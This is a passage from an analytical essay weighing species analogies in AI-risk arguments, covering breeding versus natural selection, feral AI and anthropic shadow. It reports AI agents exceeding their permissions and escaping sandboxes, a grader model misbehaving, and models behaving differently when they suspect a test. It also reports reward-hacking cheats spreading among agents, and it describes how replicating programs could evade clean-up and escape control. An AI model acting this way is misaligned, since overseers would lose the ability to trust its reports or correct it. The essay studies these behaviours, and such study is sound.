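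Pope also rejects a related prediction, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often point out that human abilities grew very fast once culture developed. Pope attributes that growth to a gap, peculiar to evolution, between how fast brains learn and how fast genes change. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the individual dies. If human culture preserves even one part in 10,000, it passes on about 120,000 updates per generation, which makes it much faster than genetic change.

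AI developers don't normally discard nearly everything their systems learn after each small adjustment, so the systems have no similar backlog of lost learning to recover. Pope compares the inference from evolution to worrying that your car will explode because another company's cars did, when that company had used landmines as hubcaps. Pope thinks AI could still improve very quickly by helping with AI research, but that would have a different cause, and developers could study it with experiments.

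*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since their causes rarely apply to AI in exactly the same form. Still, Pope is right to ask whether the cause applies to AI, and makes a good case that the cause of the sudden growth in human abilities does not. The squirrel example is harder to dismiss, because natural selection acted on what squirrels did, not on why they did it, and developers also mostly score what a model does. Both processes can therefore reward the right behaviour while producing the wrong motive.

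### How precise is training?

Developers have advantages that natural selection lacked. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding rather than natural selection, and points out that developers choose the training material and decide what to reward. Gradient descent also adjusts every part of the network in a useful direction, whereas evolution depends on helpful mutations occurring. A language model can explain in detail what its developers want from it, while a squirrel has no concept of spreading its genes.

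The same essay accepts that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. It also interprets chatbots' flattery differently from Yudkowsky and Soares. Developers wanted people to enjoy using their chatbots, so training may have produced the behavior they rewarded. That would be easier to fix, because developers could reward something else. If training instead tends to produce motives that nobody rewarded, choosing better rewards won't be enough.

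There is some evidence of this second problem. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. We can learn more about AI from such experiments than from squirrels. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for offering too little evidence of this kind.

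### Gorillas did not invent humans

Russell partly anticipates the third claim in *Human Compatible*, where he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. But people who build AI can choose what it will be like and test it first, whereas those apes only had offspring and did neither for their distant descendants.

AI developers can also decide how much computing power a system gets, keep it off the internet, run the same test a thousand times, and go back to an earlier version. Gorillas had no influence over how humans developed, so their fate is weak evidence about how people with these powers would fare.

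This difference makes the gorilla comparison less alarming, but it isn't evidence that inventors are safe. No inventor has made something more capable than people in every important way, so there is no record of how that turns out. People have lost control of simpler creations. Some founders, for example, have built companies that later dismissed them.

Designing AI also helps only if people use that control well. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, argued in the 2019 exchange that even if safe designs exist, one careless or greedy person could release a dangerous system. He also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. Some of their disagreement is therefore about how much risk is acceptable, which facts about apes or machines can't resolve.

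### What AI systems did in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaving AI agents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19 (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI often discovered them months later. In every case, a model had failed to follow instructions or done something its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted.

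These cases show that designing a system doesn't guarantee that it will do what its designers want. They don't show how often systems misbehave, because OpenAI didn't say how many tasks its agents had completed without trouble. They are also poor evidence of a drive to dominate, because in several of them an agent exceeded its permissions while trying to complete a task that people had given it. That is more like Russell's hypothetical robot, which resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee, than like an ape competing for rank.

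Bengio thinks training may have encouraged such behaviour. If an automated grader misses a model's cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. That resembles the squirrels' case, since the grader scores the result and not how the model got it. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, strengthened its security and extended its monitoring. But the most recent case, from 6 October, involved a model that OpenAI was using as a grader. This is a problem for LeCun's suggestion that people could build AI systems to police other AI systems, because the policing systems may need monitoring too.

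Anthropic's figures show that developers can reduce unwanted behaviour. In November 2026 it tested how often its models used files or credentials from outside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that it had deliberately weakened for the test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the results:

| Model | Share of test scenarios |
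| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The newer Mythos model did this less than a twelfth as often as the older one, even though Anthropic considers it more capable. Kovacs (2026) also reports the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. No wild species has changed how it behaves this much from one generation to the next because people disliked that behaviour, so this is good evidence that AI being designed matters.

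A rate of 3.1% is still high for a system that people use constantly. If each of 100 tasks carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Ordinary tasks should be safer than a test that Anthropic designed to tempt the model. However, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement might therefore reflect better behaviour on tasks that the model identifies as possible tests.

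## Could AI come to evolve outside human control?

If natural selection acted on AI systems, they would be an evolving population, and the comparison with other species would no longer be an analogy. Selection could give them the drives that Zador and LeCun say a designed mind need not have. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether such selection is likely and whether it has already begun.

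### What natural selection requires

Natural selection doesn't depend on genes, or even on living things. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions:

- **Variation:** the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- **Inheritance:** offspring tend to resemble their parents.
- **Differences in reproduction:** individuals with some traits leave more offspring than individuals with others.

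An equation that George Price published in the same year shows how these conditions change a population:

change in the average of *z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)] / E(*w*)

*z* is a trait, *w* is the number of successors an individual leaves, Δ*z* is the average difference between an individual and its successors, and E means the average over the population. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors.

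Suppose there are 100 AI agents, of which 50 are easy to remove (*z* = 0) and 50 are hard to remove (*z* = 1). The easy ones leave an average of 0.9 successors each and the hard ones 1.1. If successors are the same as their predecessors, the covariance is 0.05 and Δ*z* is zero, so the share of hard-to-remove agents rises from 50% to 55%. If developers instead correct the trait in 20% of the hard-to-remove agents' successors, E(*w* × Δ*z*) is −0.11 and the share falls to 44%. Correcting just over 9% would keep the share at 50%.

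A population can therefore meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still move in the direction people want.

### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development will meet the three conditions. AI systems will vary because many developers will build agents and users will adapt them to different jobs. New systems will inherit traits because developers base them on old ones, reuse training data and copy their rivals. Some systems will spread more than others because people copy the ones that work and abandon the rest. Web browsers already show this pattern. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft's next browser came to use the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

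Selection acts on finished models and their lineages when people copy, modify or drop them. This is separate from the training of a single model, which *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares to the development of one organism.

Hendrycks then argues that selection would make AI selfish:

1. Companies and armed forces compete, so they hand more decisions to AI and remove checks that slow it down.
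2. Agents with weaker constraints have more options. An agent that must not get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more.
3. These agents tend to get better results, so people copy them more.
4. After many generations, the most influential agents are selfish.
5. As AI designs more of its own successors, people lose the ability to reverse the trend.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mothers then mate again sooner. A lion doesn't need to understand this for the behaviour to spread. Similarly, a company is more likely to get rid of an AI system that is easy to deactivate than one that is deeply embedded in its operations.

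That example is convincing, since businesses do keep poor software because it is costly to replace. But a payroll program that is hard to remove doesn't seek power, so Hendrycks's argument requires selection to do much more than keep poor software in use. His main evidence is historical. People could inspect the rules of IBM's 1997 chess program Deep Blue, but they can't read today's neural networks that way. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, not that their systems became more selfish. In Anthropic's 2026 sandbox results, a harmful behaviour became rarer as models improved.

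The argument about speed is stronger. With the numbers used above, hard-to-remove agents would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 23 generations if developers did nothing to correct the trend. That would take nearly six centuries in an animal with 25-year generations, but less than four years in AI systems that people replaced every two months.

### Dog breeding is selection too

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed.

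Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed that processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case because they multiply without mutating. AI development differs from the clearest cases of natural selection in these ways:

| Feature | Clearest cases of natural selection | AI development |
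| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Descent | From one or two parents | Developers borrow ideas from many systems |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich. They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a broad sense to show that it applies to AI, then in a narrow sense, meaning blind selection, to predict selfishness. The objection is fair, because selection favours traits that help an individual reproduce, and if people control reproduction, docility can be one of those traits.

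Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when the two were writing, since people decided which ones to release, copy or abandon. Domestication doesn't make them safe, though. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could likewise select AI for lethality.

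Competition between breeders need not make their products more dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments regulate the industry. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has more uses and its workings are opaque. Another difference is that a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI system that pleased its users while harming other people would not lose customers in the same way.

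An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that the AI would have to be selfish already, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. But a tendency to deceive could come from somewhere else, such as human writing, and selection could then preserve that tendency if the deception worked. Boudry and Friederich reply that developers would probably notice the tendency and select against it over the generations.

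A feral animal descends from domestic stock but lives and breeds without human control. Boudry and Friederich concede that if superintelligent AI systems went feral and competed to reproduce, "this could pose a grave danger to human societies." Such systems might seek dominance and resist being switched off.

They add that a superintelligent AI might direct its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This isn't very reassuring, because AI would then have replaced people as the breeder.

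### The 2026 exchange

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. Domestic and feral animals differ in nearly the same way.

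Both kinds of evolution already exist in computers. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses two examples from the *PNAS* paper. In Tierra, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time inside a closed system. Nobody specifies what should evolve, and parasites have appeared among the programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code to produce new versions. The *PNAS* paper treats this as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that the agents' chances of having successors depend largely on coding tests that people chose, which makes it a breeding programme.

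*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, suggests that AI could evolve much faster than animals because it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. It might also find code that helped it survive and add that code to itself, which the South African news site Stuff compares to genes passing between organisms. It would not need great intelligence to do harm, since even the rabies virus has evolved to manipulate mammals.

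They also warn that imperfect control selects for programs that can escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a self-replicating program are running and 100 of them can evade a clean-up that deletes 99.9% of the others. After one clean-up, about 1,100 copies remain, and 9% of them can evade it. If those copies multiply back to a million and people repeat the clean-up, 99% of the survivors can evade it. The example assumes that evasion is inherited perfectly, but it shows why a second attempt with the same method may fail.

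The paper's main objection to the comparison with domestic animals is that breeders mostly selected for traits, such as milk yield or coat colour, that did not affect their control over the animals. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape.

Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. Developers select AI agents for their skill with computer systems, which would also help an agent escape. Even if that skill doesn't create a wish to escape, it would make such a wish more dangerous.

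Another objection is that people do the selecting. Once a developer publishes a model, thousands of users can copy and modify it, and some will want it to hold people's attention or get past security filters. The *PNAS* paper compares this to an ecosystem. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, where thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. Human choices still decide what spreads, so the process isn't blind and the farming comparison is more accurate. That doesn't make published models any easier to control, and Boudry accepts that such breeding can do harm, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive.

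In July, *PNAS* published *Domesticated, not feral*, a short comment by Boudry arguing that evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people can only judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests in a row, but would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

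Boudry replies that breeders have always selected animals by their visible traits, without understanding genetics. That is true, but a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog, whereas every copy of a flawed AI model has the same flaw.

Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. They accept that this self-copying did not result from evolution, but they worry that it could make an ecosystem scenario possible. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can also pass on inherited variation, though most of its mutations are fatal.

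They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precautions can also do harm, and cites countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots even though COVID itself caused far more clots. This is a good objection to a general ban on AI development, but it has little force against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Boudry supports that ban too.

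Both sides therefore agree that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, that breeding is different, and that people should prevent a move from breeding to blind selection. They disagree about whether current development is bringing that move close. Müller and colleagues think it is, because developers select for abilities that weaken their own control. Boudry thinks developers still firmly control reproduction and are selecting for helpful, obedient systems. Hendrycks goes further than either, arguing that market competition already amounts to natural selection.

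Szathmáry and Boudry also expect different results if AI does go feral. Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Computer viruses are limited evidence for this, since by Boudry and Friederich's own account most don't mutate.

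Boudry also notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. This is usually true, but there are exceptions when hosts have no history with a parasite. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked the spread of chytrid fungi to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, including 90 presumed extinct. A better reason for hope is Boudry's suggestion that people could use domesticated AI against feral AI, a kind of help the amphibians didn't have.

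### How domestic species turn feral

Domestication is not always permanent. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia et al., 2019) lists feral populations of most familiar farm animals, including pigs, horses, goats, sheep, cattle and chickens. American mink went feral within about 80 years of people starting to breed them. Genes from 23 of the 25 most important domesticated plants have turned up in wild populations, though the escape of a few genes is a much smaller change than a crop going feral.

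These figures count a species if it escaped anywhere, so they don't show how likely any one herd or field is to turn feral. Most farm chickens never leave the farm. Breeding can also make escape very difficult. Maize, for example, can hardly spread without people because its kernels stay attached to the cob. The largest AI models are similarly limited as long as they need expensive specialised chips, but smaller models can run on an ordinary laptop.

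Camels in Australia show how fast a feral population can grow. Between about 1870 and 1920, people imported as many as 20,000 camels to carry goods across the dry interior. When trucks and trains took over the work, many owners turned their camels loose. By around 2010 there were roughly 600,000. If 10,000 were free in 1930, the population grew by only about 5% a year. A government programme removed some 160,000 between 2009 and 2013, but hundreds of thousands remained.

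People valued camels for their ability to cross deserts with little water, and this also let the animals live there without people, though nobody had bred them to escape. Gering and colleagues suspect that other traits people bred for, such as fast growth and high fertility, may often help feral populations get started too. This supports the concern about AI, because an agent that people had selected for finding software faults and working unsupervised would already have skills useful outside human control.

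Australia's rabbits, by contrast, are evidence that domestication can leave animals badly equipped for life in the wild. Domestic rabbits arrived with the first British settlers in 1788, and people brought in many more over the following decades, but these rabbits did not spread across the continent. In 2022 Joel Alves and colleagues traced the invasion mainly to a single shipment of 24 rabbits in 1859. Those rabbits had substantial wild ancestry, which the researchers suggest helped them to spread. AI has no wild ancestors from which it could recover the traits it lacks.

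According to Gering and colleagues, feral animals keep some of the traits people gave them while new conditions change others, so going feral doesn't simply reverse domestication. An escaped AI might therefore remain fairly docile at first. But if it made copies that varied, those best at avoiding deletion would leave more successors, and the earlier selection for docility would provide less and less protection.

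### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another without reproducing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code just to pass the test.

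In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. But when agents worked in teams and could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated. Models differed greatly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

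This was contagion, but not yet natural selection. The agents varied in whether they cheated, but Vaid didn't delete the honest agents or make extra copies of the cheats, so they didn't differ in how much they reproduced. There was also little inheritance. The underlying models stayed the same, and the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. In that case, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat, compared with 32% without one. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents tested on a second problem cheated.

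Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of inheritance, and ideas can evolve as people copy them. On that view, cheats themselves might evolve, rather than the agents that use them. But natural selection could improve a cheat only if different versions passed on their differences and the versions that spread best became more common. Vaid showed that cheating spreads, not that cheats improve in this way. A company could easily add the missing steps, though, by automatically copying the instructions of agents that passed its tests and deleting those of agents that failed. If the tests were faulty, cheats would then leave more successors.

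In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately met all three of Lewontin's conditions. Each run had 20 agents that used the same AI model and differed only in their standing instructions. The agents earned money by answering arithmetic problems. When one went bankrupt, the researchers gave its replacement an altered copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable agents.

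In one market, wrong answers cost money, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, agents paid for each unit of text they produced but not for wrong answers. They came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The researchers never told the agents the payment rules or whether their answers were right, so the agents could not have planned these changes.

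Wrong answers became common, although nobody selected for them, because the instructions that produced shorter answers also produced worse ones, much as breeding chickens for fast growth made lameness more common. Boudry is right that people who control reproduction can choose which traits to favour, but they may get other traits as well. In this case a breeder could easily have noticed the problem by checking the answers. A harmful trait that appeared only in rare situations would be much harder to spot.

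The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction | Who controls copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog breeding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breeders |
| Feral camels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody, within a closed system |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Researchers |
| Pilgrim and colleagues' markets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Researchers |
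| Vaid's networks | Yes | Very little | No | Researchers, who made no copies of successful agents |

### When should people intervene?

The difference between breeding and an ecosystem is of little use to regulators unless they can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that *PNAS* published in July, propose checking for five things:

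- Whether the system can copy itself or start new agents on its own.
- Whether prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one agent to the next.
- Whether those features change, for example when agents rewrite their instructions or people merge models.
- Whether something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection.
- Whether the system has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser, rented computers or robots.

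The middle three correspond to Lewontin's conditions, and the others help show whether people could still control the process. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents would meet the middle three, but they could not copy themselves, so the researchers could end the experiment at any time.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record each agent's descent, as breeders record pedigrees, and to accept firm limits. For instance, agents should not be able to obtain computing power or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers should be able to revoke any variant.

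These limits are clearer than a general warning, but not all of them can be measured yet. An inspector could check whether an agent had rented a computer by itself. It is harder to say how much memory must pass between agents before it counts as inheritance, and Rana and Singh give no figure. Their rules would also be hard to enforce for models that anyone can download, because a developer can't revoke copies on other people's computers or make those people record every change.

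## How much can a comparison with other species prove?

An analogy can explain an idea well and still be poor evidence that the idea is true. Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees makes it easy to see how a strong animal can end up at the mercy of a cleverer one. But whether people will end up at the mercy of AI depends on facts about AI that we can't learn from chimpanzees. Reassuring comparisons with dinosaurs have the same limitation.

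The phrase "second species" offers a picture of AI, and it misleads people when they mistake that picture for a working model. A working model would predict what a given kind of training produces, and experiments could prove it wrong. People who use the phrase mostly take AI's drives for granted.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of AI, has compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but as an adult it could tear its keeper's face off, no matter how well the keeper raised it.

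People also raise golden retrievers, which rarely hurt anyone. The chimpanzee is a good example if the aim is only to show that a friendly young animal can become dangerous. To show that AI is likely to become dangerous, Cotra would need a reason for choosing the chimpanzee over the dog. There could be one, since retrievers are gentle because people bred dogs for thousands of years, while a chimpanzee in someone's house is still a wild animal. The choice therefore depends on whether training an AI is more like breeding a dog or hand-rearing a chimpanzee. Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about much the same question.

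People also tend to judge the other side's analogies more strictly. Cotra rejects the comparison between AI and Google Maps because programmers wrote code specifying what Google Maps should do, whereas nobody writes out a language model's behaviour. That is a good objection, but an equally strict critic could object that chimpanzees, unlike language models, don't learn from human writing, and that nobody adjusts a chimpanzee's brain after every mistake. People who offer reassurance about AI do this too when they dismiss the comparison with gorillas but cite the dinosaurs.

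Everyone accepts some analogies and rejects others. This isn't inconsistent, and it is unfair only if we apply a test to one analogy and not to its rival.

The comparison with other species is one of many used for AI. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies, including aliens, brains, slaves, weapons and electricity. It also lists "animal", meaning something that can act partly on its own and is less competent than a person. That analogy raises questions such as who is liable for the harm an AI does and whether it deserves protection from abuse. The second species argument instead compares humans to the less competent animals.

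LawAI warns that several analogies are always possible and that any of them may leave out a key trait of the technology. It also suggests that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true when lawmakers choose a metaphor to frame a law, but people who use gorillas to predict what AI will do are making a forecast, which can be wrong.

### What could replace analogies?

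The obvious alternative is to reason directly from how people make and use AI. Companies train AI on human writing, keep the systems that customers trust, and give those systems jobs that people used to do. On this view, AI will probably improve in steps and governments will regulate it more as its effects grow.

This account may well be more accurate for the next few years than any story about apes. But it is also a picture, and calling it a straightforward extrapolation assumes that present trends will continue. Nobody has a theory that predicts how an AI more capable than people would behave. People who give up analogies may therefore end up relying on unstated ones, which are harder to criticise.

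A sensible compromise is to keep analogies but treat them as weak evidence, below reference classes and models that experiments can test. Analogies and reference classes differ in degree. Megafauna are a fairly good reference class because biologists mostly agree on which animals belong in it. If one person cites gorillas and another answers with dogs, they are exchanging analogies, even if they call them reference classes.

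It also helps to pair each analogy with a rival and ask which of the two AI resembles more:

| Comparison | Rival | What would decide between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gorillas beside humans | Dogs that humans bred | Whether people keep control of which AI systems get copied |
| Mammals beside dinosaurs | Mammoths beside hunters | Whether AI wants something that people have or need |
| Feral camels | Maize, which can hardly spread without farmers | Whether AI can keep running without people |

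The questions in the last column are all about AI, so further research on animals won't answer them.

### If AI is unlike anything before

People who fear AI often respond to a reassuring precedent by saying that AI is different, because it could take over all mental work and electricity and the internet did not. This may be right. But if AI is so unlike everything before it that we can learn nothing about it from past technologies, then we can't learn anything about it from the fate of the gorillas either.

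The reply can also become impossible to refute with any evidence. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so no past case matches it exactly. A believer can assume that a superintelligence would be clever enough to get around any obstacle, and can name a new difference whenever a critic finds a new precedent. This may partly explain why people who know the same facts give probabilities of catastrophe as far apart as 1% and 50%.

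We also have reason to distrust long chains of reasoning about a system nobody has seen. Historians have large archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists disagree about how much the internet has added to GDP. Predicting the effects of something unprecedented should be harder than explaining past events.

Still, some differences are relevant. Electricity did not replace lawyers, but that is weak evidence about AI because we can identify the mechanism electricity lacked. It had no way to do a lawyer's thinking, and AI already does some of it.

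A difference can also weaken the precedents on one side and leave the other side's alone. It does so when it removes the cause of the outcome in one case but not in the other:

| Difference | Alarming precedent | Reassuring precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People build and test AI | Weakens the gorilla case, since gorillas had no say in what humans became | Doesn't weaken the case of past technologies, which people also built and tested |
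| AI might plan around people's defences | Doesn't weaken the gorilla case, since humans can out-plan gorillas | Weakens the cases of dinosaurs and trains, which could not do this |
| AI doesn't eat | Weakens the mammoth case, since hunters wanted meat | Weakens the case of lions and cheetahs, since a lion stops hunting when it is full |
| No AI has yet surpassed people in every important ability | Weakens every case | Weakens every case |

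The general claim that AI is unprecedented belongs in the bottom row. It is a reason to be less certain, but not by itself a reason to think catastrophe is more likely. The precautionary principle can still apply, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with gorillas.

### Technologies that turned out safe

*AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* criticises a reassuring argument used by LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen. They point out that past fears of technologies such as the printing press and trains were exaggerated, and infer that people are probably exaggerating the risks of AI too.

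But the technologies on such lists are there because they turned out to be safe. Arguing from them is survivorship bias, the mistake of treating cases that passed some test as if they represented all cases. People who warned against using airships for mass transport were right, as were those who warned about certain pesticides and food additives. According to the essay, the opposite argument, from a list of dangerous technologies, would be just as weak.

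A reader's comment on the essay gives a better reason for optimism. Early engines often caught fire, and engineers made them safer by learning from the fires. This explains why a technology became safe, so we can ask whether the same process would work for AI. It would if people could correct their early mistakes, but the fear is that a sufficiently capable AI might leave them no chance to do so.

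### Would anyone be here to notice?

A less obvious kind of survivorship bias may affect the claim that powerful creatures have come and gone and life has continued. If an earlier catastrophe had ended all life on Earth, nobody would be here to know about it. Anyone who studies the past will therefore find that life survived, however dangerous the past was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. In their simplest model, *P* is the probability that a disaster happens in some period and *Q* is the probability that humans survive it. Given that humans are here now, the probability that the disaster is in their past is

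*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The disaster strikes 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets that escaped gives 550 with people on them. Only 50 of the 550, or about 9%, have the disaster in their past. People who took 9% as their estimate of the risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

The deadlier the disaster, the worse the problem becomes. Survivors would never find a disaster that nobody could survive in their own planet's past, even if it struck 99% of planets. Ćirković and colleagues point out that if a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck Earth in the last million years, no geologists would exist to find its traces.

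Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this bias doesn't exist. Survivors know how often disasters happened in their past, and they also know that they have survived for a long time, which is evidence that the risk is low. Thomas concludes that these two effects cancel out.

For example, suppose people have a longer record, covering ten equal periods in their past, with one disaster, which they survived. They know that *Q* is 10% and want to know whether the risk per period is 10% or 50%.

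| | Risk of 10% per period | Risk of 50% per period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of exactly one disaster in ten periods | 38.7% | 0.98% |
| Chance of surviving that disaster | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 3.87% | 0.098% |

The record is about 40 times as likely if the risk is 10%, so the survivors should strongly favour the lower figure. The chance of surviving is the same in both columns, so once people know how many disasters there were, they can learn nothing more about how often disasters happen from having survived them.

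Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill could use Earth's history to estimate the risk in the ordinary way. People on Earth have the same evidence about eruptions as Jill, so they should reach the same estimate.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with Russian roulette. Suppose you pick one of two six-chamber revolvers at random, one with a single bullet and the other with five. You fire it once at yourself and survive. You could not have observed any other result, but there is now a five in six chance that you picked the safer gun.

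Thomas's argument is convincing, though it depends on disputed assumptions about how people should reason from their own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also limits its conclusion to the case where only one world exists. If Thomas is right, life's long survival is good evidence that natural disasters that could end all life are rare.

It is still very weak evidence about AI, because no AI existed then. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the risks that humans create, and say that it is generally hard to learn about such risks from statistics of the distant past.

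Most comparisons between species don't have this problem. The proposed bias applies only to dangers that could have destroyed our own species or its ancestors. Mammoths and moa were not our ancestors, so people would be here to study them whether or not they had died out. The count of 46 extinct megaherbivores out of 57 therefore needs no correction for this bias.

In two partial exceptions, the observers were bound to come from a surviving line. If the dinosaurs had exterminated the mammals, there would be no humans, so any human who looks back will find that mammals survived. If Neanderthals had replaced modern humans, they would now be asking why modern humans had disappeared.

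Ordinary selection is a bigger problem for these comparisons. Thomas describes someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has died of a heart attack. This is weak evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had already lived to 100. If ten young people had been chosen at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence. The gorillas and Neanderthals in essays about AI are like the centenarians, and the full list of large mammals is more like the young people.

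### How far should a weak analogy move anyone?

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. An analogy with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the odds to 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14%. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows the right starting probability or the right ratio for the gorilla analogy.

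| Likelihood ratio | Probability after starting at 10% |
| --- | --- |
| 0.67 (weak reassuring analogy) | 7% |
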